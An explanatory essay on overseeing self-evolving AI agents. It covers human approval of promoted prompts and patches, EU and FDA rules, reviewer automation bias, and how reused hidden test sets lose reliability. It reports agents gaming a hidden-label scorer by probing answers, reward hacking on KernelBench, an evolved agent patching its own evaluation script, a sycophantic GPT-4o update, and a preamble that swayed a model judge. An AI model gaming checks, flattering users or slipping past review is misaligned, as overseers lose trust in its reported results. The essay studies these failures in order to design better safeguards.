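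## The view that a person should approve each promotion

Trustworthy labels for an agent's latest work must ultimately come from people. Supporters of the fourth view would use human judgement more directly, by having a named person review each candidate that passes the automatic checks. The candidate would reach users only if that person approved it.

Supporters of human approval mainly argue that an automatic gate can only compare a candidate with a standard that somebody set earlier, and cannot check whether that standard still captures what the developer wanted. For example, Wahi's optimizer deleted the tax rules from a compliance agent's prompt. A lawyer reviewing the new prompt would probably have asked why the agent no longer looked for tax clauses.

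They also point out that an evolved prompt is easier to inspect than a retrained model, because a support manager can read a new sentence about refunds, while nobody can read a change to billions of weights. Someone also has to answer for the change. If an agent starts refusing legitimate refunds, a log entry showing an increase from 26 to 28 will not satisfy customers and regulators, who will want to hear from a person who knows why the new version went live and has the authority to withdraw it.

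Few people propose sign-off for promotions inside the loop, where there can be dozens in a run. The proposal concerns deployment.

### Developers who approve evolved patches

Program repair has used human approval the longest. *Fixing Bugs in Your Sleep* (Haraldsson, Woodward and colleagues, 2017) describes a program of about 25,000 lines that a rehabilitation centre in Reykjavik used for scheduling and client records. When a user's input caused an unexpected error, the program logged it. After the last user went home, the program generated variations of that input as new tests and evolved patches until one passed every test or the working day was about to begin. The developers then received a report of possible fixes, which they could accept, edit or discard.

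The system fixed 22 bugs in six months. The developers accepted 14 of the recommended patches unchanged, removed unnecessary edits from four, and slightly changed the other four. The centre's maintenance costs roughly halved.

Haraldsson and colleagues needed the developers because their tests were weak. The new tests checked only that the error had gone, so any output counted as correct. In one case, the program failed when a user searched for a meeting space without giving a time, and the accepted patch made it default to eight in the morning. A test can confirm that the search no longer fails, but not that eight o'clock is a sensible default. That depends on how the centre uses its rooms, and a developer who works there can judge it in seconds.

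These were good conditions for review, since the developers knew the code and saw less than one bug a week, and each patch contained one to five edits. But nobody independently checked the patches they accepted. No other bugs were found after any update in those six months, though a patch that quietly gives a wrong answer may go unnoticed. Developers who worked with GenProg's incorrect patches, for example, gave no sign of having noticed the errors.

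Facebook used the same arrangement on a much larger codebase. Its tool SapFix proposed patches, and engineers decided whether to deploy them. Facebook's *Finding and fixing software bugs automatically with SapFix and Sapienz* describes the engineers as "always in the loop" and reports that reviewers had accepted some patches for production.

Later figures from the company, now called Meta, suggest that this approval was more than a formality. From February to April 2025, a newer repair agent published 1,589 patches after each had passed the originally failing test, a model judge and the company's automated test system. Engineers reviewed 1,285 of them and accepted 405, or about 32%. In a sample of 100 review comments, 47 said the test was already fixed or had been unreliable to begin with. Another 11 concerned live systems that the agent did not understand. For example, a person who knew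 the system caught a patch that had passed the tests but would have removed a setting still in use.

### Consent before an agent replaces itself

*MOSS* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that rewrites its own harness but needs the user's approval to apply the changes. The system collects conversations that went badly, has a coding agent change the harness's code, and tries the new version on the same tasks. It then notifies the user and keeps the old version in place until the user gives a command to apply the new one. Before deciding, the user can ask to see the plan, the code changes, the build logs and the scores.

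In the published trial, MOSS worked on four tasks, including checking whether a company had met its deadlines for urgent support tickets. It added 177 lines of code across three files, and the average score rose from 0.25 to 0.61. The experimenters set the consent step to approve automatically so that the trial could run unattended, so the result is not evidence of what a user would have decided. On three of the four tasks, the new version still averaged below the grader's pass mark of 0.75, so a careful user might have asked for another round.

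Users may also find it hard to judge the information on which their consent depends. They normally inspect the evidence and give the command by talking to the agent that is about to be replaced, so many may read only its summary of the change. Someone who complained about a badly handled support ticket may not be able to assess 177 lines of harness code. The scores also cover only the failures that prompted the change, so users cannot use them to weigh losses on other tasks. In their later theory paper, Cai and colleagues acknowledge that even with user approval and rollback, the new agent may do worse on tasks that the old one handled well.

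Companies can set stricter rules. In AWS's *Evolve agent prompts, tool calls, and configurations to reflect evolving business needs*, a prompt moves from draft to review, active use and then archive. The release software blocks a prompt from active use unless it has both an approval and a high enough evaluation score. Each prompt has a named owner, a stated purpose and a version history that lets the team restore an earlier version within minutes.

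AWS also warns against treating prompt changes as too small to review, because unreviewed edits add up to drift that nobody is responsible for. This matters more when an automated loop writes the edits, since it can make as many small changes in one night as a developer would in months.

### What European and American rules require

The European Union's AI Act and the American rules for medical devices both allow a provider to define some changes in advance, and neither requires a person to approve every change to a prompt.

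Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include many used in recruitment, education and medical devices. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The article does not specify who must approve a new version.

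Article 43(4) of the AI Act requires a new conformity assessment, which establishes whether a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements, after any "substantial modification" to the system. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the regulation think tank CERRE, explains that a change is substantial if it was not foreseen or planned for in the original assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

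Article 43(4) adds that changes to a system that continues to learn after release are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the original assessment. Under *Recital 128*, which accompanies the article, the assessment must also have covered those changes. The recital describes such learning as automatically adapting how a system carries out its functions. An evolution loop does this even though the model's weights stay fixed, so a provider could reasonably argue that a loop with well-defined limits qualifies for this exemption.

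The limits would have to be specific. CERRE's list of changes that may affect compliance includes new tools, altered safeguards, and revised system prompts that unlock new capabilities. A plan only to "improve the prompt" would cover almost anything and give an assessor little to assess. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing its guidelines on where to draw the line.

Changing a system can also shift legal responsibility for it. A company that makes a substantial modification to a vendor's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's obligations. This could happen to a retailer that runs its own evolution loop on a recruitment agent it bought, even if it wrote none of the original software.

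The EU amended the Act in July 2026. The amending regulation, reproduced in full in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves Articles 14 and 43(4) unchanged but postpones the high-risk rules. The rules for listed uses such as recruitment will apply from 2 December 2027, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms in *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. The rules for AI in regulated products will apply from August 2028. For some of those products, the Commission may limit particular requirements, including human oversight, where other EU law already gives equal or better protection.

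The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has a more developed procedure. Since December 2022, US law has allowed the maker of a medical device to submit a predetermined change control plan. FDA guidance from December 2024 asks makers of AI-enabled devices for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. Once the FDA has authorized the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without a new submission. The plan can include changes that the software makes automatically, but not changes to the device's intended use.

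Under this approach, the regulator approves the test, the pass mark and the permitted kind of change in advance, and the test result then determines whether each version is accepted. This is a compromise between human sign-off on each version and the statistical view, and it works only if the people who approve the plan can foresee what the changes might do.

### Two releases that escaped human judgement

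The best-known case of a company overriding its reviewers involves a model update, not an evolved prompt. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later.

OpenAI explained the decision in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published that May. The automatic evaluations had looked good, and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers had said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but no evaluation specifically measured sycophancy, so they had no score to support their concern. OpenAI chose to launch. One of the update's new training signals came from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI believes helped weaken the restraints on flattery. Users in the trials may have liked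 the model partly because it flattered them.

The testers noticed something the metrics had missed, which supports requiring sign-off. But OpenAI did have human approval, since people decided to launch. The testers lacked the power to stop a release because of a concern they could not quantify. OpenAI has since said that it will treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch even when the metrics are good. The case doesn't show how often testers have felt uneasy about updates that turned out to be harmless, and a company would need to know that before letting testers block a launch over every such doubt.

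xAI's failure was simpler. On 14 May 2025, its chatbot Grok began to bring up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated questions on the social network X. xAI said that someone had made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt, directing it to give a particular response on a political topic, and had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. It promised to publish Grok's prompts and to add controls so that employees could not change them without review.

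A person made that change, so it is weak evidence of how well reviewers judge a loop's output. It does support AWS's advice to enforce approval in the release software instead of relying on convention. A loop with write access to the live prompt can bypass a review policy as easily as an employee can, even if nobody intends it to.

### How much reviewers catch

Sign-off is only useful if reviewers notice bad candidates, and a good score may make them less likely to. In a 2023 study of automation bias, Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Inexperienced radiologists chose the right category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%. A reviewer who sees "passed all checks, up five points" before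 examining a candidate is in a similar position.

Frequent requests create a different problem, because people may stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic warned of this in March 2026, when it reported that users of its coding agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of the agent's requests for permission. Meta's engineers accepted 32% of the patches they reviewed, but the two settings differ in several ways. For example, a permission request interrupts someone who wants the task finished, whereas Meta's engineers were deciding what to add to code they would have to maintain.

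A high approval rate does not prove carelessness, because most of the requests may have been harmless. What matters is how many of the bad ones a reviewer stops. Suppose a share b of the candidates that reach the reviewer are bad, and the reviewer rejects a share c of the bad ones and a share f of the good ones. The share of approved candidates that are bad is then

b(1 − c) / (b(1 − c) + (1 − b)(1 − f))

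Suppose a reviewer catches half of the bad candidates and wrongly rejects a tenth of the good ones. If 20% of the candidates are bad, review reduces the share to about 12% of those approved, and more than half of the rejections are correct. If better automatic gates have already cut the share of bad candidates to 2%, review reduces it to 1.1%, but about nine in ten rejections are mistakes. The developers who have to deal with those rejections will press the reviewer to be more lenient.

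Reviewers may also miss a larger share of bad candidates when these are rare. In a visual search experiment published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Reading prompts is a different task, but a similar effect could make a reviewer who performs well in training less alert after a month of good candidates.

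Some evidence from software development is more encouraging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., July 2026) followed 802 developers at a company that had ordered them to double their output with AI. The number of proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the company later reversed did not rise, so review apparently did not break down under the extra work. Still, a constant share of twice as many changes means twice as many reversals, and developers reverse a faulty change only if they notice the fault.

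People also seem to be better than current models at judging work that has no clear right answer. *TASTE*, published by Baig, Joren and Benton in August 2026, used 92 pairs of AI safety proposals to test judgments of which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human experts. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one scored below it.

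This is a point in favour of having human reviewers judge what is worth doing. It also means experts would disagree with the labels on almost a quarter of the pairs. Choosing between two versions of an agent should often be easier than choosing between two research proposals, because the reviewer can look at what each version did.

### Whether evolved prompts stay readable

Most current proposers write in ordinary language because a language model drafts the edits. Any support manager could assess, for example, the instruction to compare the merchant a customer named with the one on the order card. But a loop keeps whatever scores well, and the score doesn't favour text that makes sense to people unless the developer adds that requirement.

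*RLPrompt* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning to choose a prompt's words. The prompts were often ungrammatical gibberish, yet they improved the model's performance and kept much of their effect on other models. A reviewer can at least recognize such a prompt as unreadable, and the developer can then reject it and accept some loss of performance.

Other optimized prompts are grammatical and easy to understand, but a reviewer can't tell from reading them why they work. In *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts* (2024), Battle and Gollapudi had language models optimize prompts for school arithmetic. One of the best asked the model to plot a course through turbulence and had it begin its answer as a captain's log, in the style of *Star Trek*. Promptbreeder's one-word prompt "SOLUTION" is another example.

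A prompt that looks sensible but does not do what it appears to do is probably more dangerous. A reviewer could easily have mistaken the stock preamble that swayed Wahi's judge for an improvement in thoroughness. The model Piao and colleagues tested was poor at predicting an edit's effect from its text. Human readers might do better, but the experiment did not include any.

Readability therefore helps most with reviewing changes to the agent's instructions. A reader can spot a missing refund rule, a new permission or an instruction that conflicts with company policy, but has to observe the agent to learn how its behaviour has changed.

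Long prompts are also harder to review. A loop that adds a rule for each failure can expand a one-page prompt to the length of a manual, and the reviewer may read each new rule carefully without noticing that it contradicts one written months earlier. When the proposer can also edit code, as in MOSS, the reviewer has to be a programmer.

### What to show the reviewer

A useful review file for the customer-service candidate from the first section would be short:

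- **The difference in text**, compared with the version now in use. A comparison with the previous candidate would hide how far a series of small edits has moved the prompt.
- **Every case whose outcome changed**, with the transcripts from both versions. There are eight of these, five wins and three losses. The three losses deserve the most attention, because they may reveal a task that the new prompt has broken.
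- **Remaining failures and warnings**, including any case in which the agent should have refused a request and did not.
- **Provenance**, meaning which failures prompted the edit, which model wrote it, how many candidates the loop tried and which version of the evaluator scored them. A two-case lead means less if it belongs to the best of twenty candidates.

The order of presentation may matter as much as the contents. To limit automation bias, the reviewer could first read the eight pairs of transcripts and choose the better one in each, without knowing which version produced which transcript or how the evaluator scored them. The software would then reveal the scores. If the reviewer prefers the incumbent in several cases that the evaluator counted as wins for the candidate, the evaluator probably needs repair, and the developer learns this before the release.

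The reviewer should also be someone whose own target doesn't depend on the score, and must be free to reject a candidate without a metric to justify it. OpenAI's testers could express doubts, but the company based its decision on the metrics.

This review takes time, so the number of candidates has to stay small. A statistical gate can help by filtering candidates before they reach the reviewer. If each promotion in ZayxShawn's planted-improvement experiment had needed a person's approval, the PACE gate would have cut the reviewer's work by about two thirds.

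### When one approval can cover many changes

Reading every candidate becomes impractical when a company runs many agents or a loop produces changes daily. People's use of coding agents already reflects this. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that new users of Claude Code let it approve its own actions in about 20% of sessions, while experienced users did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. They seem to have moved from approving each step to intervening when they notice a problem.

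A developer can approve a class of changes in advance, much as under the FDA's plans. This is defensible if the class has clear limits that software can enforce, the tests cover the harm such a change could do, and the team can detect a bad version and reverse it quickly. For the customer-service agent, the class might include new wording for clarifying questions, but it should exclude anything that affects who receives a refund, which tools the agent may use or when it must refuse. Those changes alter what the company has decided to do, so someone with the authority to make that decision should approve them.

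Even a well-designed plan can miss effects outside the system it covers. CERRE describes a hypothetical hospital where one program rates the risk of surgery and passes the rating to other programs, including one that monitors patients for deterioration after the operation. The maker of the first program recalibrates it under a plan approved in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. But the monitoring program's alarm thresholds are based on the old ratings, so its performance may fall although nobody has changed it. Evolved agents that pass work to each other could have the same problem. Advance approval should therefore name the systems that depend on the agent's output, and the tests should include those systems.

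Small changes that each stay within the limits can also add up to a large one. A blanket approval therefore needs an expiry date or a cap on how far the current version may differ from the last one a person reviewed. Once the loop reaches the cap, a person should compare the two versions and decide whether to renew the approval.

### An experiment with planted bad candidates

None of these studies tested the central claim, that sign-off stops bad candidates that the automatic gates let through. Meta's acceptance figures show that engineers reject many patches, but not how many bad ones they accept. The mammography study included cases with known errors, but its participants were reading images, not reviewing prompts or agent policies. MOSS included a consent step, but no person made the decision.

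A direct test would mix planted bad candidates with real ones that had passed the gates. One planted prompt might omit a rule about refusing refunds, a second might add phrases that raise a model judge's score, and a third might handle common requests better but fail on a rare, important one. The experimenters would send the same stream through the automatic gates alone, through the gates plus a reviewer who sees a summary and the score, and through the gates plus a reviewer who gets the full file and judges the transcripts blind. They would count the bad candidates released, the good ones rejected and the hours spent.

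The study would have to be large. It would need about 90 planted bad candidates for each form of review to have the usual 80% chance of detecting a difference between reviewers who catch 50% of them and reviewers who catch 70%. If one candidate in twenty were bad, each form would require about 1,800 reviews. A higher share of bad candidates would save time but would probably make the reviewers look more alert than they would be in practice.

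A company could collect much of this evidence during ordinary work by planting an occasional bad candidate in its review queue, with software that prevents it from going live. Airport security similarly inserts images of fictional weapons into the X-rays that screeners inspect. Over a year, the company would learn what share of bad candidates its reviewers catch and whether that share falls as they get used to approving good ones.

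## Whether a hidden test set stays reliable when it is used again and again

Human reviewers can read only a few candidates, so an automatic gate has to screen the rest. Most gates score every candidate on the same hidden cases, sometimes for months. Some people think the scores stay reliable as long as the proposer never sees the cases, while others think any hidden set becomes less reliable as it is reused.

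Scores on a gate set can be misleading because of selection or feedback. Selection means picking the highest of many noisy scores, which favours lucky candidates even if the proposer gets no information about the cases. Feedback means that each result from the gate reveals some information about the hidden cases, which the proposer can use to produce later candidates.

### How far luck can carry the winner

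Suppose a loop scores 200 candidates on 40 cases, and each candidate would pass 60% of all possible cases. The standard error of one score is

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 40) ≈ 0.077

or 7.7 points. On average, the highest of 200 independent draws from a bell curve lies about 2.75 standard errors above the mean. The winner should therefore score about 81%, which is 21 points too high, although it is no better than the other 199.

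Trying more candidates inflates the winner's score only slightly more. With 2,000 candidates, the score would be about 27 points too high. Adding cases has a much larger effect. With 200 candidates and 400 cases, the score would be less than seven points too high.

These figures assume that the candidates' errors are independent, but in a real loop every candidate faces the same 40 cases. If those cases happen to be easy, all the scores rise together, but the winner still depends only on the cases where the candidates' results differ. Two unrelated agents that each pass 60% would disagree on about 19 of the 40 cases, while two edits of the same prompt might disagree on four. If every pair of candidates disagreed on only four, the expected overstatement would fall from 21 points to about 10.

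That is still as large as many of the reported gains from loops. A developer can correct for this by scoring the winner once on cases not used to choose it, because luck on one set of cases does not carry over to another.

### How answers reveal hidden cases

Feedback can do more damage than selection, as Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show with an attack on machine-learning competitions. The company Kaggle hosts many of these. Contestants see a set of questions, submit their predicted answers and get a score on a public leaderboard, while Kaggle keeps the correct answers hidden. For yes-or-no questions, the attack takes no skill at the task:

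1. Submit many lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that got at least half the answers right.
3. For each question, take the majority vote of the kept lists.

Each kept list agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. With 40 hidden answers and 200 random lists, the final list would match nearly 90% of the answers. Blum and Hardt tried the attack on a simulated leaderboard with 4,000 hidden answers. The final list scored much better than chance on those answers, but no better than chance on 8,000 other questions.

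A contestant who changes one answer at a time needs even less information. If the gate keeps whichever version scores higher, acceptance means the new answer is right and rejection means the old one was. Forty submissions therefore reveal all 40 answers, even though the gate returns only yes or no. If the gate requires a lead of three cases, it rejects every change to a single answer, so the rejections reveal nothing.

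Changing chosen answers works only if the contestant can see the questions. The developer of a customer-service agent can hide the whole conversation as well as the correct outcome. The proposer then cannot write an answer for a particular customer, though it can still adapt to the set as a whole. If many of the 40 conversations happen to be about late deliveries, prompts that stress deliveries will tend to score best, and later prompts will build on them.

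### The reusable holdout

Statisticians study this problem as adaptive data analysis, in which each question may depend on the answers to earlier ones. Without that dependence, reuse does little harm. If a developer fixes k candidates before seeing any scores, the chance that at least one score on n cases is wrong by more than ε is at most

2k × exp(−2ε²n)

With 1,000 test cases, the scores of 200 candidates will all be within 6.7 points of their true values with at least 95% probability. With 20,000 candidates, the margin would widen to only 8.2 points.

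This argument fails once earlier answers shape later candidates. According to *The Generic Holdout*, the number of questions that n cases can support grows exponentially with n if the questions are independent of earlier answers, but only in proportion to n under ordinary adaptive use. A developer can always get proportional growth by using fresh cases for every question.

Dwork, Feldman and colleagues raised the adaptive limit to roughly n² questions in *Guilt-Free Interactive Data Analysis*. Blum and Hardt point out that, under a standard assumption about computational difficulty, no efficient method can do much better in general.

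The algorithm of Dwork and colleagues, Thresholdout, protects a hidden set by answering most questions without drawing on it:

1. The program calculates a candidate's score on both the search set and the hidden set.
2. If the two scores are close, it returns the search score. The proposer could have calculated this alone, so it learns almost nothing about the hidden cases.
3. If the scores differ by more than a threshold, it returns the hidden score with a little random noise, and deducts one from a budget.
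4. When the budget runs out, the developer retires the hidden set.

The program also adds noise to the threshold. KDnuggets' *Big Idea To Avoid Overfitting* (2015) summarises the two principles: reveal nothing unless the analyst has overfitted, and add noise to whatever is revealed. The noise makes the answers differentially private, meaning that swapping one hidden case for another would barely change the probability of any answer. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) proves that the guarantee holds for an analyst who sees the search set, however they choose their questions.

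Apart from a constant and a factor that grows very slowly, the number of hidden cases this requires is

√B × ln(m) / τ²

where m is the number of questions, B is the budget and τ is the largest acceptable error. Consider a loop that tests 100 candidates a day for 90 days, or 9,000 in total. With a budget of 100 and an acceptable error of five points, the formula gives about 36,000 cases, before the constant. Running the loop ten times as long would raise this by only a quarter, but quadrupling the budget would double it.

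The budget seriously limits an evolution loop because proposers often overfit their search sets. With a gap like the 33 points that Nguyen and colleagues found, Thresholdout would use up some of the budget on nearly every candidate.

A developer with a few hundred cases cannot get a useful guarantee this way, but can still budget how often the test set is used. *New algorithm aimed at combating science's reproducibility problem* (2015) notes that the algorithm could warn users when they were exhausting a dataset's validity. Most evolution loops give no such warning.

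### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt get a better bound than the general theory allows by requiring an accurate score only for the best submission so far, which is all a leaderboard needs. Their mechanism, the Ladder, compares each submission's score with the best score it has reported. If the new score is better by at least a set margin η, the Ladder reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the previous best score.

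Scores run from 0 to 1, so with a margin of η, the reported score can rise only about 1/η times. If η is 0.1, it can rise about ten times in the whole competition, however many submissions there are. The reported score is nearly always the same as the previous one, so contestants learn little about the hidden test set from it.

| What the gate reports | How its worst-case error grows with k candidates and n cases |
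|---|---|
| Every score | At least √(k/n) |
| The Ladder's answers | At most (log k / n)^(1/3) |
| The best any method could do | √(log k / n) |

All three rates leave out constants, but Blum and Hardt also give a full inequality. For the loop with 9,000 candidates and a margin of ten points, about 7,900 cases are enough to guarantee with 95% probability that the final reported score is within 20 points of the truth. For 90,000 candidates, about 9,300 cases are enough. The number of cases the Ladder needs therefore grows slowly with the number of candidates, but a gate set of a few dozen cases is too small for its guarantee.

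The Ladder's practical version is less demanding and sets the margin at one standard error of the case-by-case difference between the two versions. The customer-service candidate from the first section won five cases and lost three, a lead of five points. The margin would be about seven points, so the Ladder would not accept it. Six wins and two losses would be enough, whereas PACE would require eight straight wins. Blum and Hardt acknowledge that their margin corresponds only to a significance level of roughly 0.15, with no correction for repeated tests.

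This version held up well under a stronger form of the voting attack designed to defeat it. Each new record makes the next one harder to reach by luck, so only about log k of k random submissions can set one. Blum and Hardt also reran the 1,785 valid submissions from a Kaggle photo-rating competition, which had used 3,600 cases for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the final ranking. The Ladder produced almost the same rankings as Kaggle's system, but this competition was not a hard test because contestants had barely overfitted.

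Blum and Hardt suggest an explanation for such mild overfitting. Contestants who use the leaderboard only to check whether their latest entry clearly beats their previous best are in effect running the Ladder themselves. An honest proposer may use its test scores in much the same way.

The protection weakens when several proposers share a gate set and each has its own record score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that a Ladder serving M separate accounts needs a number of cases proportional to M/ε³, where ε is the acceptable error. By this rule, nine independent proposers need nine times as many cases as one for the same acceptable error.

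### Agents that exploited a scorer with hidden labels

Nine agents with a shared scorer feature in an experiment at Anthropic, which gives the clearest evidence that hiding the labels is not enough. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, asked the agents to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one. They measured success as the share of the performance gap recovered, which is

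(trained model − weak model) / (ceiling − weak model)

where the ceiling is the strong model's performance after training on correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap on a dataset of chat preferences. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, at a cost of about $18,000.

The researchers had removed all training and test labels from the agents' workspaces. The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a remote scorer, which returned the share of the gap recovered. The agents found several ways to exploit this setup, none of which the researchers had predicted.

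In one case, an agent trained models from many random starting points, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the cycle. In another, an agent found the five test questions on which its predictions were least certain, submitted both possible answers to each and kept whichever scored higher. Learning five answers this way matters little in a large test set, but on a gate set of 40 yes-or-no cases it would add about six percentage points on average if the agent had been guessing on those five.

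Other exploits did not depend on reusing the test set. On maths problems, the agents noticed that the most common answer was often correct. On coding problems, they grouped solutions by the model that had written them and learned which groups were usually right. They also ran the code to discover the labels. These shortcuts could work equally well on new cases of the same kind, and the methods that used patterns in the maths and coding data also succeeded on a test set designed to differ from the training data. This is partly why Wen and colleagues ran the main search on the chat dataset, which offered fewer shortcuts.

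Limiting submissions helped only when agents were allowed around ten across hundreds of hours of search. When looser limits gave the agents enough feedback to work with, they rationed their submissions and used the same exploits.

Some of the progress was real. The best method also worked on the maths and coding datasets, and a second method worked on maths but not on coding. The researchers had allowed some tuning on those datasets, so they were not completely untouched tests. Another leading method gained 0.5 points on a production model, which was within the noise. The researchers suspect their own setup was at fault, but also conclude that the agents' methods tend to depend on the data and models used to discover them.

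A later project, reported in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), had better results on new tests. Its agents searched for training methods that reduced problems such as deception. They repeatedly measured progress on public benchmarks, yet the strongest methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in simulated conversations and on larger models. Using a score heavily can therefore still lead to real improvement, although the researchers needed other tests to show it.

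### AIDE² and its private scores

Weco AI's system AIDE² provides the strongest case for trusting hidden scores. In the eight-day run described earlier, Srikanth and colleagues used it to rewrite a research agent's code and selected versions by scores hidden from that agent. The program averages those scores into a grade and sends it to a separate outer agent, which proposes the next rewrite. A rewrite replaces the current version only if its grade is the highest so far.

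The program accepted seven of the outer agent's 99 proposals. The incumbent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, while Weco's human-engineered agent scored 0.749. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a sustained trend, but the number of accepted proposals is weak evidence of one. If 100 agents were equally good and their grades differed only by luck, a new best grade would still appear about four times after the first agent. In two further runs, the program accepted two and four proposals.

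The tests outside the loop are much more convincing. The final agent beat the original on four benchmarks that were not used for selection, and matched or beat the human-engineered agent on each. One benchmark involved a physics-based weather model, a kind of problem the loop had never used. A higher private grade did not always mean a better agent, since an earlier version, accepted at step 47, beat the final agent on two of the four benchmarks.

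The fall in reward hacking mentioned earlier was on KernelBench, the benchmark of graphics-processor routines. According to Noqta's *AIDE²* (2026), Weco announced in July that the rate fell from 63% to 34%, compared with 42% for the human-engineered agent. Srikanth and colleagues' September paper gives lower figures for all three agents, based on 38 combinations of a routine and a training program. Its fall from 55% to 32% therefore represents a drop from about 21 cases of hacking to 12. That fall is probably real, but the three-case difference from the human-engineered agent could easily be chance.

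Selection on private scores may not fully explain the fall in hacking, because the final agent's prompts also include a reminder that each solution will be judged on a private test and that general approaches are preferable. Srikanth and colleagues have not established which of the rewrites reduced hacking.

The run also showed that a candidate could change how a hidden test ran, which is a weakness in the gate. The private scoring script for one task crashed on every test case whenever a single case failed, and the evolved agent added a patch that prevented this. Srikanth and colleagues note that the loop repaired the evaluation instead of exploiting it. But some of the rise in the private grade may have come from the repair, and a patch that exploited the evaluation could also have raised the grade.

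### Why the two experiments came out differently

| | Automated researchers (Wen and colleagues) | AIDE² (Srikanth and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the hidden scores | The agents that submit the predictions | A separate outer agent |
| What comes back | The score for each submission | An average grade and records of the evaluation |
| How often | As often as the agents like | 99 proposals in eight days |
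| Can the recipient change one answer at a time? | Yes | No |
| New cases during the search | No | No |

The two gates differed most in how much a single query could reveal about the hidden cases. Anthropic's agents could change one prediction and see the effect on the score. In AIDE², the outer agent could only rewrite a research agent's general methods, and the grade then depended on many separate decisions by that research agent. The outer agent queried the gate about once every two hours, far more often than the limit that worked at Anthropic, but each result was much harder to trace to a particular hidden case.

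A developer can limit how much each test result reveals. An exact score on 40 cases has 41 possible values, so it can carry up to 5.4 bits of information. A yes or no carries at most one bit, and about 0.3 bits if the gate accepts one candidate in twenty. Returning nothing during the search would stop feedback, but the proposer could not build on the gate's decisions. In a study of economic forecasting, Shin (2026) ran the holdout evaluation only after the agents had finished their search, which helped to separate robust improvements from those specific to the sample.

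If a loop needs some answers from the hidden test set to continue, a yes or no with a margin seems the best compromise. The proposer can still learn from full transcripts of failures in the search set. PACE already makes a yes-or-no decision, but its guarantee does not cover feedback.

The software around the gate must also keep the cases hidden, because limiting the number of questions does not protect cases that the agent can read directly. In a talk summarised by AI Engineer (2026), Weco's Zhengyao Jiang described a run in which a loosely designed interface leaked test data to the agent in 13 ways. A strict interface reduced reward hacking to zero.

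The number of queries to the hidden test set matters less when each result reveals little, but it still affects selection. A loop can make fewer queries by sending a candidate to the gate only after it beats the incumbent on the search set. Developers should also count their own queries, because someone who reads the gate's failures and suggests an edit gives the proposer feedback, even if the software never passes it any.

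### When to replace the cases

Fresh cases are the only complete remedy for both kinds of wear, but they are expensive because somebody has to label them. If every candidate needed 40 fresh cases, a stock of 4,000 would last for 100 candidates, or one day in the example above. With a new 40-case gate set each week instead, the same stock would last almost two years.

Replacing the test cases after a set number of promotions makes more sense than replacing them on a fixed schedule, though a schedule is simple. When a gate returns only a yes or a no, and rarely a yes, most of the information it reveals about the cases comes from promotions. A promotion can also make a candidate that passed by luck the basis for later ones. A strict gate that promotes one candidate a month can keep its cases far longer than a lax one that promotes five a day.

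The developer must score the incumbent again on the new set before testing the next candidate. The incumbent's old score includes whatever luck helped it win, so a better candidate could look worse. The retired cases can move to the search set, where the proposer can learn from them.

New cases do not help if they share the flaw that an agent exploits. For example, if the most common answer to a maths problem is usually right, it will usually be right for next month's problems too, so an agent can keep exploiting this. Wen and colleagues therefore recommend testing on entirely new datasets. For a customer-service agent, these might be conversations about a different product or from another country.

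### Measuring how fast a gate set wears out

Each replacement also lets the developer measure how much reuse has inflated scores on the old test set. The loop chose the incumbent partly for its performance on the old cases, without using the new ones. If both sets come from the same pool, the average amount by which the incumbent scores higher on the old cases than on the new ones estimates how far the gate overstates its quality. One comparison between two sets of 40 cases has a standard error of about 11 points, which is too large to be useful, but averaging over a dozen replacements reduces it to about three.

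This would show how much less reliable a gate becomes in one company's loop, but not why. A controlled experiment could separate the causes by running three versions of the same loop, in which the gate returns an exact score, a yes or no, or nothing until the end. A large sealed audit set, whose results the proposer would never receive, would show the true quality of the leading candidate after 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 questions to the gate. In the version without feedback, any overstatement of quality must come from selection, and any extra overstatement in the other two versions must come from feedback. Repeating each version while regularly replacing the gate's test cases would show how much replacement helps.

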